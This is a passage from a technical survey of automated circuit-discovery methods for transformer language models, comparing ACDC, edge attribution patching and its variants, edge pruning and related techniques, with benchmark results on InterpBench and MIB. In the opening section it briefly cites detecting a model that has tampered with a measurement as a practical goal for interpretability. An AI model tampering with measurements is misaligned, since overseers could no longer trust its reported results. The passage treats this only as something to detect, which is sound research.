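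Redwood Research argues more generally that later findings can always overturn an interpretation, unlike a mathematical proof, so the practical question is whether it is the best account available. They also point out that their own practice is inconsistent, because causal scrubbing permits only the swaps that a hypothesis says are exactly harmless, yet they accept hypotheses that recover well under 100% and have no principle for deciding how much is enough.

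In a later comment on the scrubbing post, Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both the IOI study and causal scrubbing, still calls the scrubbing score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation explains. But the low scores helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability, and Shlegeris doubts that anyone has produced, or will produce, a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. On this view, researchers should judge methods for examining a model's internals by whether they help with practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with a measurement. According to a reply under the same post, some explanations of very small models have done well under scrubbing, including one of how a network learned modular arithmetic.

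The disagreement matters most when someone wants to conclude that the parts of the model outside the circuit don't matter. A partial circuit can support the claim that the name movers copy names, because several kinds of evidence agree on it and it doesn't depend on having found every other head, but it can't support the claim that nothing else in the model affects the answer. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso are referring to this second kind of claim when they say that safety measures would need more robust circuits.

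## Searching for circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by repeatedly patching every candidate component, keeping the ones that mattered, and moving a stage back toward the input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this procedure in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The researcher still has to choose the behaviour, prompts and score beforehand, and work out what each component does afterwards.

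### Greedy search: ACDC

The algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works on edges. Each head in GPT-2 small reads the residual stream three times, for its query, key and value, and every earlier component can feed each of these inputs. Counted this way, the model has 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits, or 32,491 altogether. ACDC tests them one at a time:

1. Start with a subgraph $H$ that is the whole graph $G$.
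2. Sort the nodes from output to input, so that each node comes before everything that feeds it.
3. Take the next node $v$ and go through its parents, the nodes with an edge into $v$.
4. For each parent $w$, remove the edge from $w$ to $v$ on trial. Call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
5. Leave the edge out for good if
$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$
and put it back otherwise.
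6. Return $H$ after the last node.

Removing an edge means that $v$ reads $w$'s output from the corrupted prompt. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the subgraph's, averaged over the prompts. Working backward saves a lot of effort because a component that has lost all its outgoing edges can't affect the output, so its incoming edges automatically fail the test.

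The threshold $\tau$ determines the size of the circuit. It limits how much each removal can raise the divergence but not the total increase, so a hundred removals that each fall just under $\tau$ can produce a circuit that behaves quite differently from the model. The search also runs the model once per edge for each batch of prompts. On IOI, with each head's three inputs merged into one, a search took 8 minutes on one GPU, but searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

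The best-known result is on the greater-than task. With $\tau$ = 0.01585 and the probability difference as the score, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced by hand, and together they covered all five of its component types. Conmy and colleagues wrote out the manual circuit as 262 edges, so ACDC missed about three quarters of them. This reference circuit is itself uncertain, because Conmy and colleagues had to decide which of the early connections to count.

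On IOI, an ACDC run with $\tau$ = 0.0575 returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the manual circuit. ACDC also helped researchers trace a behaviour that nobody had traced before, the choice of "he" or "she" after "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". It pointed to an MLP in layer 7 at the word "is", which they would not have guessed from the sentence. They then confirmed the route through "is" with path patching.

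#### Corrupted prompts, metric and order

These successes depend on what ACDC substitutes for the activations it removes. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered both circuits exactly at any threshold above zero when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly on both when it used activations from other inputs. On the docstring task, activations from other prompts worked better. At the same threshold, they gave a circuit of 98 edges with a divergence of 0.67 from the model, while zeros gave 177 edges with a divergence of 3.35.

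The choice of metric matters as much. To compare metrics across all thresholds, Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separated the edges of the manual circuit from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the greater-than task, ACDC scored 0.85 with KL divergence but 0.46 with the probability difference. The 68-edge result therefore depended on a well-chosen threshold, since the probability difference did badly overall. On IOI, the scores were 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference.

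One problem with the logit difference is that a subgraph can score higher than the full model. ACDC always removes heads that push against the correct answer, because removing them raises the logit difference, so it did not recover the negative name movers at any threshold. In one early experiment, the subgraph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 during a single run, while the full model's was about 3.55. With KL divergence, ACDC did recover the negative name movers, but only at a very low threshold. That run kept 443 edges, some of them from heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed.

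The order in which ACDC tests components matters when two of them can do the same job. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate. ACDC removes the head it tests first, because the other still supplies the signal, so the circuit it finds contains only the head it tests second. On the induction task, Conmy and colleagues also got better circuits by testing heads in increasing order of head number than in the order they used elsewhere.

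### Edge attribution patching

ACDC is slow because it needs a separate run for every edge. Patching individual neurons this way would be impractical, since Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to edges.

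Let $M$ be the score, such as the logit difference, and let $e$ be the activation that an edge carries. Patching the edge on a clean run changes the score by $M(e_{\text{corr}}) - M(e_{\text{clean}})$. For a small change in $e$, a smooth function is close to a straight line, so

$$M(e_{\text{corr}}) - M(e_{\text{clean}}) \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e = e_{\text{clean}}}$$

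This is the first-order term of a Taylor series. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the change is the difference between $u$'s outputs on the two prompts. Since $v$ reads the sum of the earlier components' outputs, a small change to one output has the same effect as the same change to the sum, so all the edges into $v$ share the gradient at $v$'s input. One run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of every edge.

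In an invented example with two-number activations, head A writes (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, so its output changes by (−2, 0). Heads B and C both read A's output.

| Edge | Change in A's output | Gradient at the reader's input | Estimated effect on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | (−2, 0) | (0.6, −0.3) | −2 × 0.6 + 0 × (−0.3) = −1.2 |
| A → C | (−2, 0) | (0.1, 2.0) | −2 × 0.1 + 0 × 2.0 = −0.2 |

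The score is far more sensitive to C's input than to B's, but only to the second number in C's input, which A doesn't change. Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks edges by the size of these estimates, averaged over prompt pairs, and the researcher chooses how many of the top edges to keep.

The estimates are rough. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that they explained only 27% of the variance in the effects of actually patching each edge, and were about twice as large as those effects. For the worst outliers, the score levelled off as the activation moved toward its corrupted value, while the linear approximation kept changing at the same rate.

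EAP still matched the hand-traced circuits better than ACDC overall, probably because its estimates only have to rank the important edges near the top. On the docstring task, running ACDC on the edges EAP kept gave a better result than EAP alone. Syed and colleagues recommend this combination, which uses EAP's fast estimates to shorten the list of edges and ACDC's patching to refine it.

### Where the gradient is flat

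A more serious failure occurs when the function is flat at the clean activation, which happens often in attention. When only one key changes, its attention weight follows the S-shaped sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is how far its score exceeds the combined strength of the others.

Suppose $s$ is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and take the attention weight as the score. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, so the real effect is −0.88. But at $s$ = 6 the head already attends almost entirely to this position, so the slope is only 0.0025. Multiplying the slope by the change in $s$ gives an estimate of −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, about 45 times too small. A search that relies on this estimate will discard an edge that the head's whole behaviour depends on.

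KL divergence fails completely for a similar reason. It measures distance from the clean output, so on the clean run it is at its minimum of zero, where its gradients are also zero. EAP with this metric therefore gives every edge a score of zero. Syed and colleagues had to use logit difference and other task-specific metrics.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) address both problems in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean values. The "IG" stands for integrated gradients, an older method for explaining predictions:

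$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e_{\text{corr}} + \frac{k}{m}(e_{\text{clean}} - e_{\text{corr}})}$$

With $m$ = 5 in the example, the gradients at $s$ = −0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.4 and 6 average 0.097, which gives an estimate of −0.78. KL divergence also becomes usable, because its gradient is not zero at the intermediate points. Each step needs a separate backward pass, so five steps take about five times as much compute as EAP, regardless of the number of edges.

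A straight line between two prompts can also pass through regions where the gradient is flat. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called EAP-GP that picks its path step by step based on how the model's output changes, which takes roughly twice as much computation.

#### Recomputing attention and dropping layers

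*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) deals with flat attention more directly. To estimate the effect of a query or key, the method computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after. In the example this gives the right answer, −0.88, because the score there is the attention weight itself. For all queries and keys together, the extra work takes less compute than two runs of the model. On the task shown in the paper for Pythia-12B, this change recovered most of the important nodes that attribution patching had missed.

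Their other correction is for cancellation between a head's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a head raises the score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, that effect becomes −0.99 and the estimated total falls to 0.01, ten times too small. In two of the three worst misses of this kind that Kramár and colleagues highlight, the direct effects were 5 and 12 times as large as the total effects.

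To prevent this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When the blocked layer is the one that carries the −0.9, the head's estimate rises to 1.0. The method can also give a high score to a head whose effects really cancel, and it needs 80 backward passes for a model with as many layers as Chinchilla.

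The combined method, called AtP\*, is meant to produce a shortlist of nodes. Kramár and colleagues actually patch the top nodes, in order of their estimates, to remove false positives. Then they patch random groups of the remaining nodes to put a statistical limit on how large an effect the shortlist could have missed. This last check is useful with any gradient-based method, because a missed component would otherwise go unnoticed.

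#### Predicting when the estimate is wrong

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for a way to recognise a bad estimate without patching. They add the next term of the Taylor series. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, the corrected estimate is

$$\nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

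Dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first gives a reliability score. A score well below 1 means the simple estimate is probably fine, and a score near or above 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The second term takes only one more backward pass, so a corrected estimate for one component takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass.

They also found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network (r = 0.04), which was 2 to 66 times as large. Corrections based on the neuron alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

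In the attention example, the reliability score is about 4, so the method correctly flags the estimate. A single correction is far from enough because the change is too large for one curve to follow, so Zhang and Wang also split the change into smaller steps and correct each one. The table compares the approaches on this example.

| Approach | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Real patching | −0.88 |
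| Gradient at the clean activation (EAP) | −0.02 |
| Average of five gradients (integrated gradients) | −0.78 |
| Exact attention weight, then gradient (AtP\*) | −0.88 |
| Gradient plus one second-order correction | −0.10 |
| Gradient plus second-order correction, in five steps | −0.92 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang suggest scoring every component with plain attribution patching, then correcting only those that the reliability score flags.

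### Learning which edges to keep

EAP scores each edge as if all the others were intact, and ACDC tests each edge given the removals it has already made. Neither method chooses the circuit's edges jointly. An alternative is to keep the model's weights fixed and train a set of switches, one for each part of the model.

Conmy and colleagues adapted one such method, subnetwork probing, from earlier work on finding linguistic information in networks. Each head or MLP gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which blends its clean output with its corrupted output. Training then minimises

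$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{masked model}) + \lambda \times (\text{amount of the model kept})$$

and afterwards each mask value is rounded to 0 or 1. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller circuit. The result is a set of nodes, with no indication of which connections between them matter.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the masks on edges. If $y_j$ is the clean output of component $j$ and $\tilde y_j$ its output on the corrupted prompt, component $i$ reads

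$$\sum_{j\ \text{before}\ i} \big(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big)$$

where $z_{ji}$ is the mask on the edge from $j$ to $i$. The goal is to minimise the KL divergence between model and circuit while removing at least a chosen share of the edges. Since training can't impose that condition directly, the loss includes a penalty for the gap between the share of edges removed, $s$, and a target, $t$:

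$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

The target rises during training, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ adjust to keep pushing the masks toward it. To bring each mask close to 0 or 1, the method adds random noise, stretches the result slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, and clips it back to that range. Bhaskar and colleagues also had to add a mask for each whole component, because training otherwise got stuck at circuits with too many edges.

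Memory is the main constraint. In an ordinary transformer every component reads the same running sum of earlier outputs, but here each one reads its own mixture of them, so the program has to store every earlier output separately.

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on IOI with 30 templates, on one H100 GPU. Each circuit kept about 3.4% of the edges.

| Method | Time, 200 examples | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence from the model, 200 examples |
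|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | 0.92 |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.4 hours | 3.47 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 51 minutes | 0.25 |

A circuit that guessed between the two names would have a divergence of about 0.69, so at this size only Edge Pruning did better than guessing. Edge Pruning has an advantage here because it trains on the same divergence. Its running time barely grows with the dataset because the number of training steps is fixed, and a larger dataset only means that each step uses new examples.

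The largest model they tried was CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Using 32 H100 GPUs, they searched for one circuit with written instructions in the prompt and another with three worked examples. The instruction circuit had 1,041 edges and answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. The worked-example circuit had 1,464 edges and answered 87% correctly, compared with 89% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, about 1,700 times as many as expected by chance, and those edges alone gave 73% accuracy on the prompts with instructions.

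The accuracy figures make the circuits look closer to the model than they are. The instruction circuit gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of questions, so it got some questions right that the model got wrong, and vice versa. Bhaskar and colleagues also interpreted only a small region of the circuit. A thousand edges is a tiny fraction of the model, but still too many to explain one by one.

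A search that uses training can also find a circuit where none exists. Conmy and colleagues shuffled the weights of trained networks, which destroys the behaviour, and then searched for circuits that would reproduce the original predictions. Subnetwork probing improved its score on these networks more than ACDC did, especially with zero ablation. The risk increases when the search has more freedom, as with the directions that distributed alignment search finds. Circuits found by training therefore need testing on new prompts, which Bhaskar and colleagues did.

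### Keeping token positions apart

Each head in the IOI circuit works at one position in the sentence, while head 1.4 in the docstring circuit does different jobs at two positions. ACDC and EAP, as originally used, give each edge a single score across all positions in the prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with this.

Scores with opposite signs can cancel when summed across positions. An edge that raises the logit difference by 5 at one position and lowers it by 5 at another gets a total of zero and drops out of the circuit, even though it matters at both. Summing small scores can also overstate an edge's importance. An edge that scores 0.5 at each of 20 positions gets a total of 10 and outranks one that scores 6 at the single position where the model does the relevant computation.

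To see how often this happens, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI with and without cancellation between positions. The top 1% of edges differed by 17% between the two rankings, compared with 4% when they used the same method on different samples of prompts. Replacing the sum over positions with the largest single score changed the top 1% by a similar amount.

PEAP gives every head and MLP a separate node at each position. Edges within a position get the usual EAP score. Attention heads also move information between positions, so PEAP adds edges for the query, key and value that connect one position to another. For each of these, it computes exactly what the head would write if that query, key or value came from the corrupted prompt, and multiplies the change in the head's output by the gradient at that output. This avoids the flat attention problem in the same way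 as AtP\*.

On the greater-than task, the position-aware circuits were about as faithful as those from ordinary EAP but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. A search that ignores positions has to include an edge at every position or at none, so much of its circuit is edges at positions where they do nothing.

Scoring positions separately is difficult in practice because real prompts differ in length. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject is one word, but in a sentence about the Black Plague it is two. Haklay and colleagues let the researcher divide the prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject", and add up the scores within each span before averaging over prompts. They also had a language model write and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human labels. However, this method assumes that the words within a span play the same role,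 so a mechanism that treats the first and last word of a span differently would be missed.

### Changing the backward pass

Gradients in large models are often noisy as well as flat in places. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older method, used to explain image classifiers, passes the score backward through the network by rules designed to keep the total constant from layer to layer.

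The rules treat nonlinear parts of the network as fixed numbers during the backward pass. The layer normalisation scale and the attention weights keep their current values, and each MLP neuron's activation function becomes a fixed multiplier equal to its output divided by its input. Where the network multiplies two signals together, each gets half the credit. Like attribution patching, the method requires two forward passes and one backward pass.

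Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage over attribution patching was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

The rule for attention has a drawback that these averages don't show. Treating the attention weights as constants stops credit from flowing back through queries or keys, so the estimate for the attention example would be exactly zero. The S-inhibition heads act mainly by changing the queries of the name movers, so the rule leaves out most of their effect. RelP is therefore better for finding which components supply information to the output than for finding which ones direct attention.

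### Reusing a search policy

Every method so far starts again for each behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a single reinforcement-learning agent to prune circuits for many behaviours in GPT-2 small. The agent starts from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut everything that leaves one component, or stop. The program then runs the model once and measures the faithfulness $f$, which is 1 for a perfect match with the model's predictions and 0 for a circuit with no edges. The reward is the change in

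$$w\left(1 - \frac{k}{3000}\right) - \lambda \max(0,\ f_{\text{target}} - f)$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left. The agent earns reward for making the circuit smaller and loses much more if the faithfulness falls below the target.

Khadka trained the agent on twelve behaviours, four versions each of IOI, greater-than and docstring completion. The agent was then frozen and applied to seven new behaviours, such as subject-verb agreement and acronyms. The circuits it found had between 480 and 1,175 edges. Faithfulness was 0.997 for gendered pronouns but only 0.83 for a simple syllogism. After brief further training on each new behaviour, the circuits shrank to between 290 and 700 edges and faithfulness was at least 0.89 on all seven.

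The frozen agent recovered most of the components that earlier studies had named, including all seven for pronouns. This is limited evidence, because a circuit with 628 edges can easily include a large share of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs. A stronger result is that random circuits of the same size were not faithful. The agent also can't include an edge that EAP-IG ranked below the top 3,000. Khadka acknowledges that a separate search for each behaviour still finds smaller circuits with less computation. The result therefore shows that a search procedure can carry over to new tasks, but does not yet give a reason to use one.

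### Searching without corrupted prompts

Writing matched prompts takes skill, and the choice of corruption affects the result of every search that uses them. Eleven of the thirteen search methods in the toolkit by Seth and colleagues need pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. The other two, IBCircuit and CD-T, need only clean prompts. IBCircuit trains a mask that preserves the model's performance while limiting how much information passes through. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and carries the split through the model.

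In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead write several paraphrases of each prompt for a task and compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights. Averaging the gradient over a prompt's paraphrases reduces the part that comes from its wording.

Next they group the weights by layer and by type, attention or MLP. For each group, they stack the averaged gradients into a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that the gradients have in common. They keep enough directions to account for 95% of the total squared size. Each head or MLP matrix then gets a score:

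$$\text{importance} = \text{consistency of its group} \times \text{its share of the common directions}$$

The consistency is found by scaling each gradient in the group to length one, averaging them, and taking the length of the average. It is 1 if the gradients all point the same way and close to 0 if they point in unrelated directions. The share is adjusted for the number of weights, so that a large matrix doesn't score highly just because of its size.

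On IOI in GPT-2 small, the ten top-ranked heads all belonged to the circuit found by Wang and colleagues. Across twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were comparable to or better than those from EAP and related methods. The method returns no edges, so it can't show which heads feed into which others. Zhang and colleagues still use corrupted activations to test their rankings. The loss may also still need a wrong answer to compare with the right one, as the logit difference does.

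Weight gradients measure how much a small change to a component's weights would affect the task, whereas patching measures how much the task depends on the component's current output. A head whose attention is already saturated could therefore matter a great deal and still have a small gradient. Paraphrases reduce the influence of wording but can't fix this problem.

### What each search needs, costs and returns

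"Pairs" in the table means matched clean and corrupted prompts, and a "run" is one pass of the model over a batch of prompts.

| Method | Needs | Costs | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Pairs, a metric, a threshold | One run per edge (about 32,000 in GPT-2 small) | A set of edges |
| EAP | Pairs, a metric other than KL divergence | Two runs and one backward pass | A score for every edge |
| EAP-IG | Pairs, a metric | About five times EAP | A score for every edge |
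| AtP\* | Pairs, a metric | EAP's cost, plus less than two runs, one backward pass per layer, and real patching of the shortlist | A checked list of nodes |
| Second-order correction | Pairs, a metric | About three backward passes per corrected component, more with several steps | A corrected score and a warning when the simple one is unreliable |
| Subnetwork probing | Pairs, a penalty for size | A training run | A set of nodes |
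| Edge Pruning | Pairs, a target size | A training run, under an hour for GPT-2 small and 32 GPUs for a 13-billion-parameter model | A set of edges |
| PEAP | Pairs, labelled spans if prompts vary in length | EAP's cost, plus recomputed attention | A set of edges at particular positions |
| RelP | Pairs, a metric, rules for the architecture | Two runs and one backward pass | A score for every component |
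| MechRL | Pairs, a trained agent, an EAP-IG ranking | One run per pruning step, after training the agent | A set of edges |
| Gradient spectral analysis | Paraphrases, a task loss | One backward pass per paraphrase and one decomposition per group of weights | A ranking of heads and MLP matrices |

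## Comparing search methods against known circuits and benchmarks

Two search methods often return different circuits for the same behaviour, so researchers need a way to decide which circuit is better. They can compare each circuit with one traced by hand, run the search methods on a model built to contain a known circuit, or measure how closely each circuit reproduces the model's output. These tests sometimes rank the same methods in opposite orders.

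### Agreement with hand-traced circuits

Conmy and colleagues treated the search as classifying each edge as inside or outside the published circuit. At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of the circuit's edges that the search keeps, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. A looser threshold raises both. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, or AUROC, is roughly the probability that the search ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it.

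"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compared ACDC with subnetwork probing and HISP, which ranks heads by a gradient-based score that Michel, Levy and Neubig used for pruning. It tested the methods on IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and two tiny models compiled from programs. ACDC had the largest area under the ROC curve on IOI, greater-than and one of the compiled models, but the results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and metric.

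A search can also have a large area under the ROC curve and still return many wrong edges, because so few edges belong to any circuit. Conmy and colleagues counted 1,041 edges in the IOI circuit, out of about 32,500 in the model. Suppose a search finds 80% of the circuit's edges with a false positive rate of 5%. This looks excellent on the ROC plot, but the search has returned about 830 correct edges and 1,570 wrong ones.

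The published circuits used to score search methods are doubtful too. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, counted 963 edges in the same published IOI circuit, and 235 in the greater-than circuit where Conmy and colleagues had 262. Some of the difference may come from different ways of counting. Conmy and colleagues also expect hand-traced circuits to contain unnecessary edges and miss important ones, so a search can score lower for finding a real edge that Wang and colleagues overlooked. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, scored whole paths from input to output and recovered 97.5% of the IOI circuit's nodes but only 47.6% of its edges. The comparison can't show whether the search or the published circuit is wrong about the other edges. Makou and colleagues also point out that moderate overlap between two circuits doesn't predict how faithful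 they are.

### Models with known answers

Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know which algorithm the model runs. One such model, x-proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". Given "a x b x", it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. The model has two layers with one head each, but the program doesn't use the first head or the second MLP. So the circuit has four nodes: the input, the first MLP, the second head and the output.

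Conmy and colleagues counted the edge from the input to the second head as part of the circuit, and none of their three search methods fully recovered that circuit. The only useful information this edge carries is token positions. Miller and colleagues showed that it is part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling, which all three searches had used.

When Miller and colleagues scored the searches against the circuit that is correct for resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly. They got the same result on the other compiled model, which reverses a sequence. They had also altered subnetwork probing and HISP to score edges directly, whereas the 2023 comparison had scored nodes and then included every edge between two important nodes, even edges that did nothing. The apparent differences between methods on these models therefore came from the test, and under a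 fair test the models are so easy that all three methods do equally well. Seth and colleagues warn more generally that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods.

#### InterpBench

Compiled transformers also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero, and they don't store several features in overlapping directions. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to implement known circuits, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

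Their method builds on interchange intervention training, which assigns each step of the program to a component. During training, the researchers swap that component's activation for its value on another input, and penalise the model if its output doesn't change as the program's would. This training doesn't constrain the other components. Suppose the model should compute 3x + 2, and the assigned component does so. One spare component adds x and another subtracts it. Every answer is right, and every swap of the assigned component gives the predicted result. But swapping either spare component changes the output, even though the supposed circuit leaves both out.

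Gupta and colleagues therefore added a "strictness" loss, which penalises the model whenever swapping an unassigned component changes its answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{correct output}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{assigned swaps}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unassigned swaps}}$$

with $w$ between 0.4 and 10 depending on the task. They trained the 16 main models until every swap in a validation set had the right effect. An unassigned component can still add a constant, since swapping one input for another doesn't change it. This may be why components outside the circuit did affect the output when Gupta and colleagues tried zero ablation. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely consider zero ablation unreliable.

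On the 16 models, ACDC recovered the circuits significantly better than subnetwork probing. A randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC. Plain EAP did poorly, but that result may not carry over to ordinary models. The 16 models had very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them to perfection, and small gradients would handicap EAP.

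Each InterpBench model is tiny and runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model runs many at once. Gupta and colleagues argue that methods that fail on these models will also fail on large ones. That argument is weaker if the models' training makes their circuits unusually hard for some methods to find. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also builds on the InterpBench models to test whether AI agents can explain what a circuit's components do, which scores for locating circuits don't measure.

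### Faithfulness at many sizes: the MIB benchmark

For ordinary trained models no answer key exists, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, score circuits by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour. One track of the benchmark covers circuits, and another covers methods for finding a concept inside an activation. The circuit track has four tasks:

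- IOI.
- Arithmetic, meaning sums and differences of numbers with up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, such as the colour of a box.
- Grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), split into an easy and a challenge set.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task, which leaves 11 model-task pairs. Every prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, so all methods are tested with the same ablation. Researchers develop methods on public data and submit circuits for scoring on a private test set. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data.

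#### Two scores

Let $m$ be the logit difference, $N$ the full model, $C_k$ the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. Faithfulness is

$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Mueller and colleagues didn't want the choice of circuit size to decide the winner, so they measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They summarise the curve in two ways, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

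$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A higher CPR is better, and this metric suits researchers looking for the parts that help the model get the right answer. A lower CMD is better, with 0 a perfect match, and this metric suits researchers looking for every part that matters, including those that make the right answer less likely. If a method's circuits favored the right answer twice as strongly as the full model at every circuit size, its CPR would be 2 and its CMD would be 1.

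Attribution methods usually produce different circuits for CPR and CMD. The benchmark's code ranks edges by signed score for CPR, so harmful edges come last, and by absolute score for CMD. A method can therefore have a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on the same task, as EAP-IG does for IOI in GPT-2 small.

The two largest circuit sizes are half the edges and all of them, and the calculation draws a straight line between the results at these sizes. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model would therefore have a CMD of about 0.75 and a CPR of about 0.25. Random rankings of the edges get these scores on GPT-2 small.

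#### Results by method

The table gives AUROC on one model with a known IOI circuit, built in the style of InterpBench, and CMD on four of the 11 pairs. A dash means the method took too much time or memory to run.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | ARC challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
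| Real patching of every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
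| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |

Uniform gradient sampling trains a mask over the edges. Information flow routes keeps an edge when the vector one component writes closely resembles the vector the next one reads. This requires no interventions on the model. Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG over inputs does best on average across both scores, though several others score nearly as well. On the hardest task, plain EAP did slightly better than EAP-IG.

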